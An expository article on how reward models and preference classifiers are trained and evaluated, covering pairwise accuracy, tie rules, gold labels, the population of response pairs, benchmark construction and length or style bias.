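# Evaluating reward models and preference classifiers on the full population of response pairs

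## Reward models, preference classifiers and response pairs

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores one response to a prompt, giving higher scores to responses that people would prefer. A preference classifier reads a prompt and two responses and outputs which response is better, or that they tie. Developers of large language models use both to judge quality far more often than they could ask people to. Both kinds of model learn from response pairs. Each pair is two responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled. Researchers mostly test the models on response pairs too, by counting how often the model picks the response labelled as better.

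### What the models are for

The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally improve the language model by sampling its responses and rating them with the reward model. In the last step, an algorithm makes highly rated responses more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Responses from the language model being trained are called on-policy responses.

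Best-of-N selection needs no further training. The developer draws N responses to a prompt, scores each one with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to 113 reward models, with 16 responses per prompt, all from one language model. Reward models also filter training data. Preference classifiers are the natural tool for judging which of two systems gave the better answer, and much automatic judging of chatbots uses such comparisons.

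### Training a reward model on comparisons

Annotators see a prompt and usually two responses. They mark a win, a loss or a tie, or place their preference on a graded scale, so they don't have to give any response an absolute score. Developers then convert the results into trios of prompt, chosen response and rejected response, as *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes. They often build the reward model by replacing a language model's final layer, which normally produces the next word, with one that outputs a single score.

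A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links the scores to the comparisons. If response A has score $r_A$ and response B has score $r_B$, the probability that A beats B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, $e^{-1.5}$ is about 0.223, and the probability that A is preferred is 1/1.223, or about 0.82. Equal scores give exactly one half, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Training minimizes the average of $-\ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$. This pair contributes a loss of 0.20 if the annotator chose A and 1.70 if the annotator chose B. In the second case, training narrows the gap between the scores and eventually reverses it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

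The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so their level is arbitrary. If 10 is added to both scores in the example, A has 12.0 and B has 10.5, but the difference is still 1.5 and the probability is still 0.82. The constant can differ between prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that adding any function of the prompt to the reward changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal language model under the usual RLHF objective. A score of 2.0 for a poem and 0.5 for an algebra solution therefore does not show that the poem answers its prompt better than the solution answers its own. However, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory does not restrict annotators to comparing responses to the same prompt, and a model trained on comparisons across prompts would have some data to determine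 the levels. With ordinary preference data, an evaluator should compare scores only between responses to the same prompt.

A reward model ranks all the responses to a prompt in a single order, so if it ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C. Human preferences need not be transitive in this way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitivity and the absence of differences between annotators among the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model, and notes that they often fail in practice.

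### Classifiers that read both responses

*RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes a basic preference classifier that takes a prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that the first response is better. Training treats the comparison as an instruction for a language model to follow, with the correct label as the answer. Newer classifiers often generate text before they output a verdict, such as the "generative reward models" described in *RightDiff* (2026), which first produce critiques or rationales. A typical prompt, printed in *RM-OPD* (2026), shows both responses and instructs the model to write a short evidence-based comparison and then choose A or B, with no option for a tie.

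The name "generative reward model" is a little confusing because it covers both models that rate one response at a time and models that compare two. *PaTaRM* (2025) distinguishes these two kinds from each other and from scalar Bradley-Terry models. For testing, the important difference is how many responses the model reads at once. A generative model that rates single responses behaves like any other reward model, so 32 ratings determine the order of every pair among 32 responses. A classifier needs a separate run for each pair, which takes more compute and can produce cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Its choice may also change when the two responses swap places in the prompt.

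Reinforcement learning requires a number for each response, so a classifier's verdicts must first be converted into scores. *IRPM* (2026) counts this conversion as a drawback of pairwise models. *RRC* (2026) reports that generative models clearly outperform scalar ones at ranking responses after training on the same preference data, but bring only marginal gains when they supply the scores in reinforcement learning. It attributes this to training that teaches the models to compare responses, and to verdict probabilities that are poor scores because they often move close to 0 or 1 after long reasoning.

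### Pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs that the model orders correctly. Reward models sometimes give both responses the same score, and the formula needs a rule for that. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, count such a tie as one half:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in S}\left(\mathbf{1}[r(x,y^+)>r(x,y^-)] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[r(x,y^+)=r(x,y^-)]\right).$$

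Here $S$ is the set of test pairs, $|S|$ their number, $x$ the prompt, $y^+$ the better response and $y^-$ the worse one. $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A tie counts as half a correct answer, so a model that gets seven of ten pairs right, one wrong and ties on two has an accuracy of 0.8. The half is the expected result of a coin flip, as *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) explains for pairs of scientific papers, and it keeps the chance level at 0.5 however often a model ties.

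Not everyone follows this rule, and the choice can change a model's results considerably. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested nine reward models for generated video on 8,000 pairs of clips and counted ties as wrong. Three of the models tied often: LiFT on 61% of pairs, VideoScore2 on 27% and VisionReward on 21%. The left-hand column of figures gives the published averages in percent. The other two columns are calculated from those averages and the rounded tie rates, so they are accurate to about half a percentage point.

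| Model | Ties count as wrong | Ties count as one half | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiFT | 19.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| VideoScore2 | 47.9 | 61.4 | 65.6 |
| VisionReward | 58.0 | 68.5 | 73.4 |

LiFT appears to do far worse than guessing under the strict rule, but exactly as well as guessing under the others. The leader, VideoReward, scored 73.3% and rarely ties. VisionReward ranks seventh of the nine on the published average, but it draws level with VideoReward when tied pairs are excluded. However, excluding ties also favours a model that ties on the hard pairs and decides only the easy ones, so the half-point rule seems the safest default.

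The order of the responses creates the same problem for preference classifiers. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a test on pairs of mathematical proofs, runs each pair in both orders and gives credit only if the classifier is right both times. *Open Rubric System* (2026) also runs both orders but records conflicting verdicts as a tie. Under *FormalRewardBench*'s stricter rule, a classifier that guesses at random scores 25%, and one that always picks the first response scores 0%. If conflicting verdicts earn half credit, both score 50%. A classifier's accuracy under the stricter rule is therefore not comparable with a reward model's ordinary accuracy, because a reward model's score for a response cannot depend on the order.

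### Gold labels and gold ties

The formula requires knowing which response is better. The judgement an evaluator treats as correct is the gold label, and it can come from people, a checkable answer or a stronger judge. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the first two sources. One part of its benchmark has 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the responses of two anonymous models. The other has responses to problems with verifiable answers, such as programming tasks with unit tests. For questions of fact, Malik and colleagues asked two language models to judge each response independently and kept a label only where both agreed.

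Human labels are the noisiest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may favour a longer response because it looks more helpful, or a confident one that is wrong. Two reasonable people may also disagree. Because of this noise, Lambert and colleagues put the maximum accuracy on some older preference test sets at between 60% and 70%. An accuracy of 68% on such a set may be close to the best possible, while 68% on code with reliable unit tests means the model got about a third of the pairs wrong.

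A gold tie is a pair whose gold label favours neither response, regardless of whether the reward model scored them equally. Problems with checkable answers produce many gold ties. If 8 of 32 responses to a problem are correct, 8 × 24 = 192 pairs contain one correct and one incorrect response, and the other 304 pairs are gold ties because both responses are correct or both are incorrect.

Suppose a reward model scores all 8 correct responses above all 24 incorrect ones and never gives two responses the same score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a gold tie, meaning a pair with two correct or two incorrect responses, as correct only when the model ties too, so this model's accuracy is 192/496, or 39%. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) counts half an error when only the gold labels or only the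 model's scores tie, which would raise the accuracy to 69%. If the evaluator drops the gold ties, as Frick and colleagues did with tied human votes, the model scores 100%.

An evaluation can also let the model tie. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) treats two scores as equal when they differ by less than a threshold, which it sets so that the model ties about as often as the human judges did. Malik and colleagues built a separate test for questions with several valid answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It checks that every valid answer scores above every invalid one, and that the gap between valid and invalid answers is larger than the spread among the valid ones. For ordinary pairwise accuracy, it is cleanest to leave out gold ties and state how many there were.

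### How many pairs a response pool contains

The response pool for a prompt is all the responses that the evaluator has collected for it. With $n$ responses, each can meet $n-1$ others, and this counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

Four responses make 6 pairs, 32 make 496 and 64 make 2,016, so doubling the pool roughly quadruples the pairs.

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 prompts and 32 responses to each, or 32,000 responses in total (the numbers are invented). Each prompt has 496 response pairs, so there are 1,000 × 496 = 496,000 pairs. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the gold label favours one response in every pair. If the evaluator wants a result that describes all 496,000 pairs, those pairs are the population.

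The benchmark of Frick and colleagues has almost this structure. Its checkable part contains 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, which makes 1,267,280 possible pairs, including pairs with tied gold labels. To measure pairwise accuracy, they sampled five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect response, for a total of 12,775 pairs, or about 1% of those possible. They sampled pairs because they wanted to test language models as judges on the same task, and these models cannot easily compare 32 responses at once.

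Nearly every test set is a small selection of this kind, and the accuracy depends on the selection as well as on the model. On the benchmark of Lambert and colleagues, the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM got 99.4% of the ordinary chat pairs right, but only 65.1% of the pairs in a harder chat section, which includes trick questions and responses that differ only subtly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues define accuracy with respect to a distribution of pairs, and they warn that a benchmark figure may mislead when its prompts or responses differ substantially from those in the reinforcement learning run. Park and Marcotte had found a similar dependence in 2012 for methods that predict which proteins interact. In the illustration, a test set of 2,000 pairs would cover 0.4% of the population, and the evaluator could make the same reward model look excellent or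 mediocre by choosing different pairs.

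## Deciding which population of pairs the score should describe

An evaluator defines a population of pairs by choosing the prompts, the responses to each prompt, and the rule for pairing those responses. The illustration with 1,000 prompts and 32 responses to each used the simplest rule, which pairs every response with every other response to the same prompt. An evaluator could keep the same prompts and responses but pair only the best response to each prompt with the other 31. This would shrink the population from 496,000 pairs to 31,000 and remove every comparison between two weaker responses.

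In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues write the choice of pairs into the definition of accuracy. For a prompt $x$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over unordered pairs of responses, the accuracy of a reward model $r$ is

$$\text{acc}_{x,\mathcal{D}}(r)=\mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\}\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\text{sign}(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))=\text{sign}(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y'))\big]\Big].$$

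Here $r_G$ is the gold reward, a score that ranks responses in the same order as the gold labels. The sign is 1, 0 or −1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. The pool and the pairing rule determine $\mathcal{D}$. Accuracy on a set of prompts is the mean of the per-prompt accuracies.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* makes one particular choice of $\mathcal{D}$. It draws two responses independently from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the language model that supplies the candidates in best-of-N selection, and defines the pairwise error as

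$$\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}(r)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\,|\phi_r(y,y')-\phi_{r_G}(y,y')|\,\big],$$

where $\phi$ equals 1 if the first response scores higher, one half for a tie and 0 otherwise. Under this definition, responses that the language model writes often also appear in more of the pairs.

Suppose a language model answers a prompt with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and the reward model misorders only B and C. If the three possible pairs count equally, its error is 33%. If pairs are instead weighted by how often two independent draws produce them, its error is only 2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 6%. Excluding the 46% of pairs that contain the same answer twice raises this to only 11%. An evaluator who removes duplicate responses from the pool therefore changes the population that the score describes.

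### Matching the pairs to the use

Best-of-N selection needs pairs from a single generator, sampled with the settings that the finished system will use. The prompts should be the ones it will receive in use, as Razin and colleagues note. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proves that if the pairwise error over two draws is small, best-of-N selection with a well-chosen N achieves an optimal win rate against the reference model. If N is too large, the procedure can still pick poor responses that happen to score highly. The pairwise error can miss this problem because two random draws are usually typical responses, while the highest score among 64 may belong to a very unusual one. With a large N, it would be wise to check comparisons among the top-scoring responses too.

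During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only on-policy responses to the training prompts. These responses change as training proceeds, so a pool from the starting model represents only the beginning of the run. The evaluator can save the language model at several points, draw a new pool from each version and keep the results separate. Before the first run, no later versions exist, so pools from earlier runs of a similar model are probably the best substitute. Frick and colleagues sample 32 responses per prompt partly because, they say, choosing among that many shifts the response distribution about as far as reinforcement learning does.

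Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, try an approach that requires less work. They keep an existing test set but give each example a weight that grows with the probability of its responses under the language model. The probability of a long text is tiny, so they take the $L$-th root, where $L$ is the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model produces one at a time). A 200-token response with an average probability of 0.5 per token then gets 0.5 instead of about $10^{-60}$. Taking the root makes the weights much more even than the true probabilities, and no weighting can add responses that the test set lacks. In their experiments, weighting did not consistently make accuracy a better guide to the results of training.

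Measuring how well a reward model ranks language models requires pairs with one response from each of two generators. Accuracy on pairs from the same generator cannot replace this. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points to every response from generator X because of X's formatting. The bonus cancels when two of X's responses are compared, so accuracy within each generator stays the same, but X rises in the ranking. A reward model may also easily distinguish a strong generator from a weak one, yet do no better than chance at choosing between two responses from the strong one.

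### Which pairs the main benchmarks contain

Lambert and colleagues introduced the RewardBench benchmark in 2024, and Malik and colleagues followed it with RewardBench 2. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compares the responses of many generators to prompts from real users. Frick and colleagues created the Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) benchmark. A newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), tests whether reward models can follow different preferences about style.

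| Benchmark | Prompts | Responses | Pairing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 | Two per prompt, often from a strong and a weak source | Chosen against rejected |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 20 models and some people | One correct against three incorrect, except in one domain |
| RMB | 3,197 | 14 models | Unequal quality scores, less than 2.5 points apart |
| PPE, human votes | 16,038 votes | 20 models | Two different models |
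| PPE, checkable answers | 2,555 | 32 per prompt, all from one model | Five correct–incorrect pairs per prompt |
| RMGAP | 13,164 | Four per prompt, from a set of seven models | One fitting response against three others |

RewardBench builds a large difference into many of its pairs. In the chat section, 100 pairs compare GPT-4 Turbo with the much weaker Alpaca 7B, and another 28 compare responses rated 10 with responses rated 1. The code pairs compare a correct program with a buggy one, and many of the safety pairs compare a refusal with harmful text. The set is useful for checking particular skills, but it doesn't resemble the pool of any one generator. Its chat pairs come closest to the task of ranking models of very different strength.

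RewardBench 2 uses more realistic prompts, about 70% of which are previously unused queries from real users. In the domain for precise instructions, the wrong responses are models' failed attempts to satisfy a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u, as checked by a program. In the Focus domain, the three wrong responses answer a slightly altered version of the prompt. In the factuality domain, some of the wrong responses come from models instructed to make subtle errors, which may differ considerably from the mistakes a language model makes without such instructions.

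A reward model passes an ordinary RewardBench 2 item only if it scores the correct response above all three incorrect ones, so guessing gives 25%. *RM-OPD* splits each item into three comparisons, which raises the chance level to 50%. It also lists only 633 items, which matches the combined size of the math and safety domains. For the original RewardBench, it lists 2,171 of the 2,985 pairs, which matches the number left without the chat sections. Two papers can therefore both report "RewardBench 2 accuracy" for different populations of pairs.

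Pairwise accuracy does not determine how often a model picks the best of four responses. Zhou and Li found a highest pairwise accuracy of 69.97% on RMGAP. If errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, a model with that accuracy would rank the best response above the other three in about 34% of cases (0.6997³). The highest accuracy at picking the best of four was 49.27%, so the errors must cluster on certain prompts or responses. An evaluator who cares about best-of-N selection should measure it directly.

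For RMB, Zhou and colleagues chose 14 generators from the top to the bottom of public leaderboards and had GPT-4 score each response on a five-point scale. They paired responses with different scores, dropped pairs with gaps of 2.5 points or more, balanced the number of pairs at each remaining gap and prioritized pairs from different models. This left over 18,000 pairs. If all 14 generators had answered every prompt, there would be 91 pairs per prompt and 290,927 in total, so RMB would contain about 6% of them. Its population suits ranking different models on everyday requests, but its mix of quality gaps is artificial. RMB also has best-of-N lists, though these were not designed to contain samples from a single generator. When human annotators checked 200 pairs, they agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness comparisons and 78.0% of the harmlessness ones.

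The two parts of PPE describe different populations. The Chatbot Arena votes compare 20 popular models, most of them strong, with an average of about 84 votes for each of the 190 possible pairings. Frick and colleagues adjusted the sample so that each model appeared about equally often, which makes it better for comparing models but less representative of the site's traffic. They also test whether a reward model ranks the 20 models in the same order as the voters do, which is the right test for a reward model that will rank generators.

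The other part of PPE comes closest to best-of-N selection, since all 32 responses to a prompt come from the same model. However, it does not cover every prompt the four generators attempted. Frick and colleagues dropped prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct, with exceptions for tests with few answer options. The remaining prompts normally have between 4 and 28 correct responses out of 32. The filter removes prompts where the only correct answers may be lucky guesses, but it also removes hard prompts with one to three sound solutions, where a good reward model could help the most. An evaluator who wants to know how best-of-32 selection performs on all prompts would have to restore the ones that were dropped.

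RMGAP shows that the same two responses can carry opposite gold labels under different prompts. For each original prompt, Zhou and Li generated four responses that differed in formality, length and three other aspects of style. They then had a language model write new prompts, each best suited to one of the four responses. In an example about armed robbery, one prompt is a request for a precise legal definition, and another is a request for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Zhou and Li also required the styles to differ by a minimum amount, so RMGAP contains few of the near-identical pairs that one generator often produces.

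Benchmarks for single fields narrow the prompts instead. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) tests legal preferences, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests judgements of long research reports, with 160 pairs, 138 groups of three and some groups of four. Fewer than 1% of the reports exceed a scalar reward model's input limit. The evaluation cuts off the end of those reports, so the model judges only part of the response that the gold label describes.

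### Comparing the current scores

The highest published RewardBench 2 score appears to be 85.0, which *Skill-RM* (2026) reports for a system built on the language model Qwen3.5-27B. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 84.1. The Skywork-Reward-V2 version built on Qwen3-8B scores only about 78 on RewardBench 2, but it beats the Llama version on RMGAP's pairs, by 69.97% to 67.99%. A developer choosing between these two versions would therefore choose differently depending on which benchmark they used.

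*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the best PPE results in its comparison for the Qwen version, with 70.6% on human votes and 75.1% on checkable answers. The comparison does not include the Llama version, so these may not be the best results overall.

Their RMB column requires more caution because it appears to mix two measures. It is headed "Pairwise", but its values for GPT-4o (73.8) and the reward model ArmoRM (64.6) match the overall scores of Zhou and colleagues, which average pairwise results with harder best-of-N results. On pairs alone, GPT-4o scored about 81.5% and ArmoRM 72.5%. The column's 78.0 for the new model of Wang and colleagues evidently covers only pairs, because the model's best-of-N results were 65.7% and 61.2%. Its lead over ArmoRM is therefore closer to 5 or 6 points than the apparent 13, and it trails GPT-4o. It is unclear which measure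 the column's highest value, 81.2 for the Qwen version of Skywork, represents.

### Averaging over pairs or over prompts

Once the pairs are fixed, the evaluator still has to decide how much each prompt counts. Let $a_x$ be the accuracy on prompt $x$, $m_x$ its number of pairs with a clear gold label, and $n$ the number of prompts. The two usual averages are

$$\text{pair average}=\frac{\sum_x m_x a_x}{\sum_x m_x},\qquad \text{prompt average}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_x a_x.$$

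Suppose two prompts have 32 responses each. The first has 16 correct responses, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 correct–incorrect pairs, and the reward model orders 240 of them correctly, or 93.75%. The second has only 2 correct responses, which gives 2 × 30 = 60 pairs, and the model orders 30 of them correctly, or 50%. The pair average is 270/316, or 85.4%, while the prompt average is 71.9%. The first prompt has 81% of the weight in the pair average because its even split between correct and incorrect responses produces more pairs.

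For best-of-N selection, the prompt average is usually the better choice because each prompt leads to one selection, however many informative pairs its pool contains. The same argument applies to reinforcement learning when each training prompt gets the same number of responses. Razin and colleagues also average over prompts in their definition for a set of prompts. A pair average makes sense when each comparison matters on its own, for example when a preference classifier has to label a large collection of pairs and each wrong label does about the same harm. The two averages are identical if every prompt contributes the same number of pairs, as in the checkable part of PPE, which has five pairs per prompt.

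Many benchmarks then average again over sections or domains. RewardBench gives its chat section, with 358 pairs, the same weight as its reasoning section, with 1,431, so an average chat pair counts four times as much as an average reasoning pair. RewardBench 2 weights its six domains equally, although the Focus domain has 495 prompts and the precise instructions domain has only 160.

This last average can change which model ranks higher. In the results of Malik and colleagues, which weight the six domains equally, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 79.5 and the Qwen version of Skywork scores 78.4. If every prompt counts equally instead, the published domain scores give Gemini about 80.4 and Skywork about 84.4. Neither weighting is wrong, but few applications will receive equal shares of prompts from these domains, so evaluators should recompute the average with the mix they expect.

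### The case for curated pairs

A random sample of pairs from a particular use is the obvious test set for describing that use, but many of those pairs are gold ties, and people often disagree about the rest. Lambert and colleagues chose pairs in which one response is better for a reason that someone can verify, such as a bug or a false statement, and they expect a good reward model to get all of them right. When a model disagrees with the label on such a pair, the model is almost certainly wrong.

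Curated pairs also make it easier to tell models apart. Suppose two reward models both order 90% of the pairs in a population correctly, and on the remaining, harder 10% one gets 70% right and the other 50% (again invented numbers). Their accuracies differ by only 2 points on the whole population (97% and 95%), but by 20 points on a test made only of the harder pairs. Malik and colleagues had a similar aim with RewardBench 2, on which leading models score at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. RM-Bench, another curated set, varies the style of responses to test whether style interferes with how the model scores content.

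Frick and colleagues object that altered responses give a biased picture of how errors look and occur. A reward model may learn to recognise traces of the alteration and still miss ordinary mistakes. The objection applies most strongly to pairs with planted errors, and less to curated sets that collect natural responses and check them afterwards, as RewardBench 2 does for mathematics. But even when the pairs are natural and correctly labelled, we still don't know how often such pairs occur in use. A model that scores 70% on difficult pairs could be 97% accurate on the whole population, as in the example, or much less accurate if most pairs in the population are difficult.

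It therefore seems best to use curated sets to discard weak reward models and find specific faults, and to take the main accuracy figure from the evaluator's own population. The evaluator should define that population in writing before looking at any scores. For a chatbot that will use best-of-16 selection, it might consist of 1,000 random prompts from last month's users, 16 responses to each from the deployed model at its normal settings, and all 120 pairs per prompt except gold ties, with every prompt weighted equally.

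## How common and easy pairs dominate an overall accuracy

An evaluator who divides the test pairs into classes, with each pair in exactly one class, can write the overall accuracy as a weighted average. Let $M$ be the number of pairs, $m_c$ the number in class $c$, and $k_c$ the number of those that the model orders correctly. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\sum_c k_c}{M}=\sum_c \frac{m_c}{M}\cdot\frac{k_c}{m_c}=\sum_c w_c\,a_c,$$

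where $w_c$ is the class weight and $a_c$ the class accuracy. (If every prompt counts equally, $w_c$ is the total weight of the pairs in the class and $a_c$ their weighted accuracy.) A class with 90% of the pairs has nine times the influence of a class with 10%, even if any competent model gets nearly all of the larger class right.

This can reverse the ranking of two models. In the following invented example, some pairs have one clearly better response, and the others have two responses of similar quality.

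| Model | Clear pairs | Close pairs | Test set with 90% clear pairs | Population with 30% clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 60% | 94.2% | 71.4% |
| B | 92% | 70% | 89.8% | 76.6% |

On the test set, A scores 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 60 = 94.2 and leads by 4.4 points. In the population, it scores 0.3 × 98 + 0.7 × 60 = 71.4 and trails by 5.2 points. The two models tie when 62.5% of the pairs are clear. The last two columns use the same class accuracies for each model and differ only in the share of clear pairs.

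If $v_c$ are the class weights of the test set and $w_c$ those of the population, the test set overstates the population-weighted accuracy by

$$\sum_c (v_c-w_c)\,a_c.$$

For A this is (0.9 − 0.3) × (98 − 60) = 22.8 points, and for B it is 0.6 × 22 = 13.2 points. A property of pairs can therefore distort the overall accuracy only if its classes make up different shares of the test set and the population, and the model's accuracy differs between those classes. The properties below often meet both conditions, as does training overlap, which needs separate treatment.

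Reweighting also assumes that each class of pairs is about equally hard in the test set and in the population. If close pairs contain planted errors in the test set but natural errors in the population, the overall accuracy will be wrong even with the correct weights.

### Quality gap

Suppose a reward model's score equals the true quality of a response plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The error in the difference between two scores then has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt2$, and the model orders a pair with quality gap $\Delta$ correctly with probability $\Phi(\Delta/(\sigma\sqrt2))$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A gap of $0.5\sigma$ gives 64%, a gap of $\sigma$ gives 76%, and a gap of $3\sigma$ gives 98%. Real errors are less regular, but the same reward model can have almost any accuracy between 50% and 100%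 depending on the gaps in the test set.

Gold labels are also less reliable on close pairs. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, independently of the model's own mistakes, a model with true accuracy $a$ has a measured accuracy of $a(1-e)+(1-a)e$. If $a$ is 70% and $e$ is 20%, the measured accuracy is 62%. Some of the drop on close pairs therefore comes from label errors, and an evaluator may want to collect more judgements for these pairs than for clear ones.

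Published accuracies of reward models by quality gap are hard to find. The nearest measurements are for automatic metrics that score summaries. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) tested whether such metrics rank pairs of summarization systems in the same order as human judges. It used Kendall's $\tau$, which without ties is the share of pairs in agreement minus the share in disagreement, so the pairwise accuracy is $(1+\tau)/2$. On one dataset, the metric BERTScore had a $\tau$ of 0.77 (about 88% accuracy) over all pairs of systems, but only 0.42 (about 71%) on the 20% of pairs whose scores were closest.

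The older metric ROUGE, which counts word sequences shared with a human-written summary, did worse. Its correlations over all pairs were 0.45 and 0.73 on two datasets. For systems at most 0.5 ROUGE points apart, the average improvement recent papers had reported, the correlations fell to 0.08 and 0.0. Its rankings were therefore close to random on the comparisons researchers mostly used it for. However, the first dataset has only 16 systems, which form 120 pairs, so the closest 20% are just 24 pairs. Deutsch and colleagues warn that this is too few for a firm conclusion, and that the human judgements may not be precise enough to separate similar systems.

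They formed their classes from the metric's own scores, because users of a metric see only those scores. An evaluator could do the same with a reward model to learn how far to trust its choice between two responses with close scores when no gold label exists. But two reward models will then have different pairs in their "close" class, so comparing their accuracies there would be misleading. A comparison between models should instead define the gap from the gold judgements. With human ratings, the gap is the difference between the two average ratings. With several votes on each pair, it can be the size of the majority, and with code, the difference in the share of unit tests passed. Answers marked only right or wrong have no graded gap, but the share of correct responses to a prompt is a rough measure of its difficulty and can be used instead.

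How hard an error is for reward models to detect also depends on how it was produced. When Malik and colleagues built the factuality domain of RewardBench 2, they tried taking the incorrect responses only from models answering normally, only from models instructed to make subtle errors, or from both. Reward models had the most trouble with the errors from models answering normally. An evaluator who uses both kinds should keep them as separate classes.

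### Length and style

Reward models often favour long and heavily formatted responses, partly because of their training data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a finding that annotators chose the longer response in 56–63% of the pairs in open preference datasets, and that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score. Accuracy then depends on whether the better response is also longer.

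In ordinary data, it is hard to tell whether a model chose a response for its content or its style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by presenting each response in three styles. It has 1,327 prompts about chat, safety, mathematics and code, each with one correct and one incorrect response. GPT-4o wrote most of the responses, by default as detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. For chat, the researchers used a special prompt to induce factual errors, which people then checked. For mathematics and code, they sampled repeatedly to get both correct and incorrect answers. GPT-4o then rewrote every response as plain text without changing the content, and summarized the plain text into a concise version.

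Combining three correct versions with three incorrect ones gives nine pairs per prompt, or 11,943 in total. The pairs form a 3 × 3 table, which Liu and colleagues divide into three equal classes:

- Easy accuracy covers the three combinations in which the correct response has the more elaborate style.
- Normal accuracy covers the three in which both responses have the same style.
- Hard accuracy covers the three in which the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

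The first two rows below are from the original tests, the three Skywork-Reward-V2 rows from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), and the last row from Wang, Donoway and Murfet.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (0.6B, Qwen3) | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 74.4 |
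| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B, Qwen3) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B, Llama 3.1, 40M) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |
| Reward model built on Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |

The model in the first row had the best average in 2024, yet it did worse than guessing on hard pairs. Its accuracy on them was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Guessing would score about 50%, so the responses' style must have reversed many of its decisions. SOLAR instead did worst when the correct response was the more elaborate one.

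By 2025 the best models had largely overcome this problem. The 40M version of Skywork-Reward-V2, for example, scores only 4 points lower on hard pairs than on easy ones. But the Gemma model in the last row, which is from 2026, still has results like those of 2024 models. It was trained on an older public preference dataset.

The difficulty of the three classes varies by domain. In chat, a concise correct response averages 40 tokens and the formatted version 423, while in code the averages are 503 and 664. A hard chat pair can therefore have a tenfold difference in length, which is rare in hard code pairs. The 2024 leader still did surprisingly badly on hard code pairs, probably because it had difficulty finding errors in the code, so even a small difference in style could determine which response it ranked higher.

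An average over the three classes can also hide a large change in a model's behaviour. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested a correction that estimates how length affects a reward model's scores and subtracts that effect. For the reward model FsfairX, the RM-Bench average barely changed, from 71.33% to 71.28%, but accuracy on hard pairs rose from 49.8% to 80.1% and accuracy on easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 59.6%.

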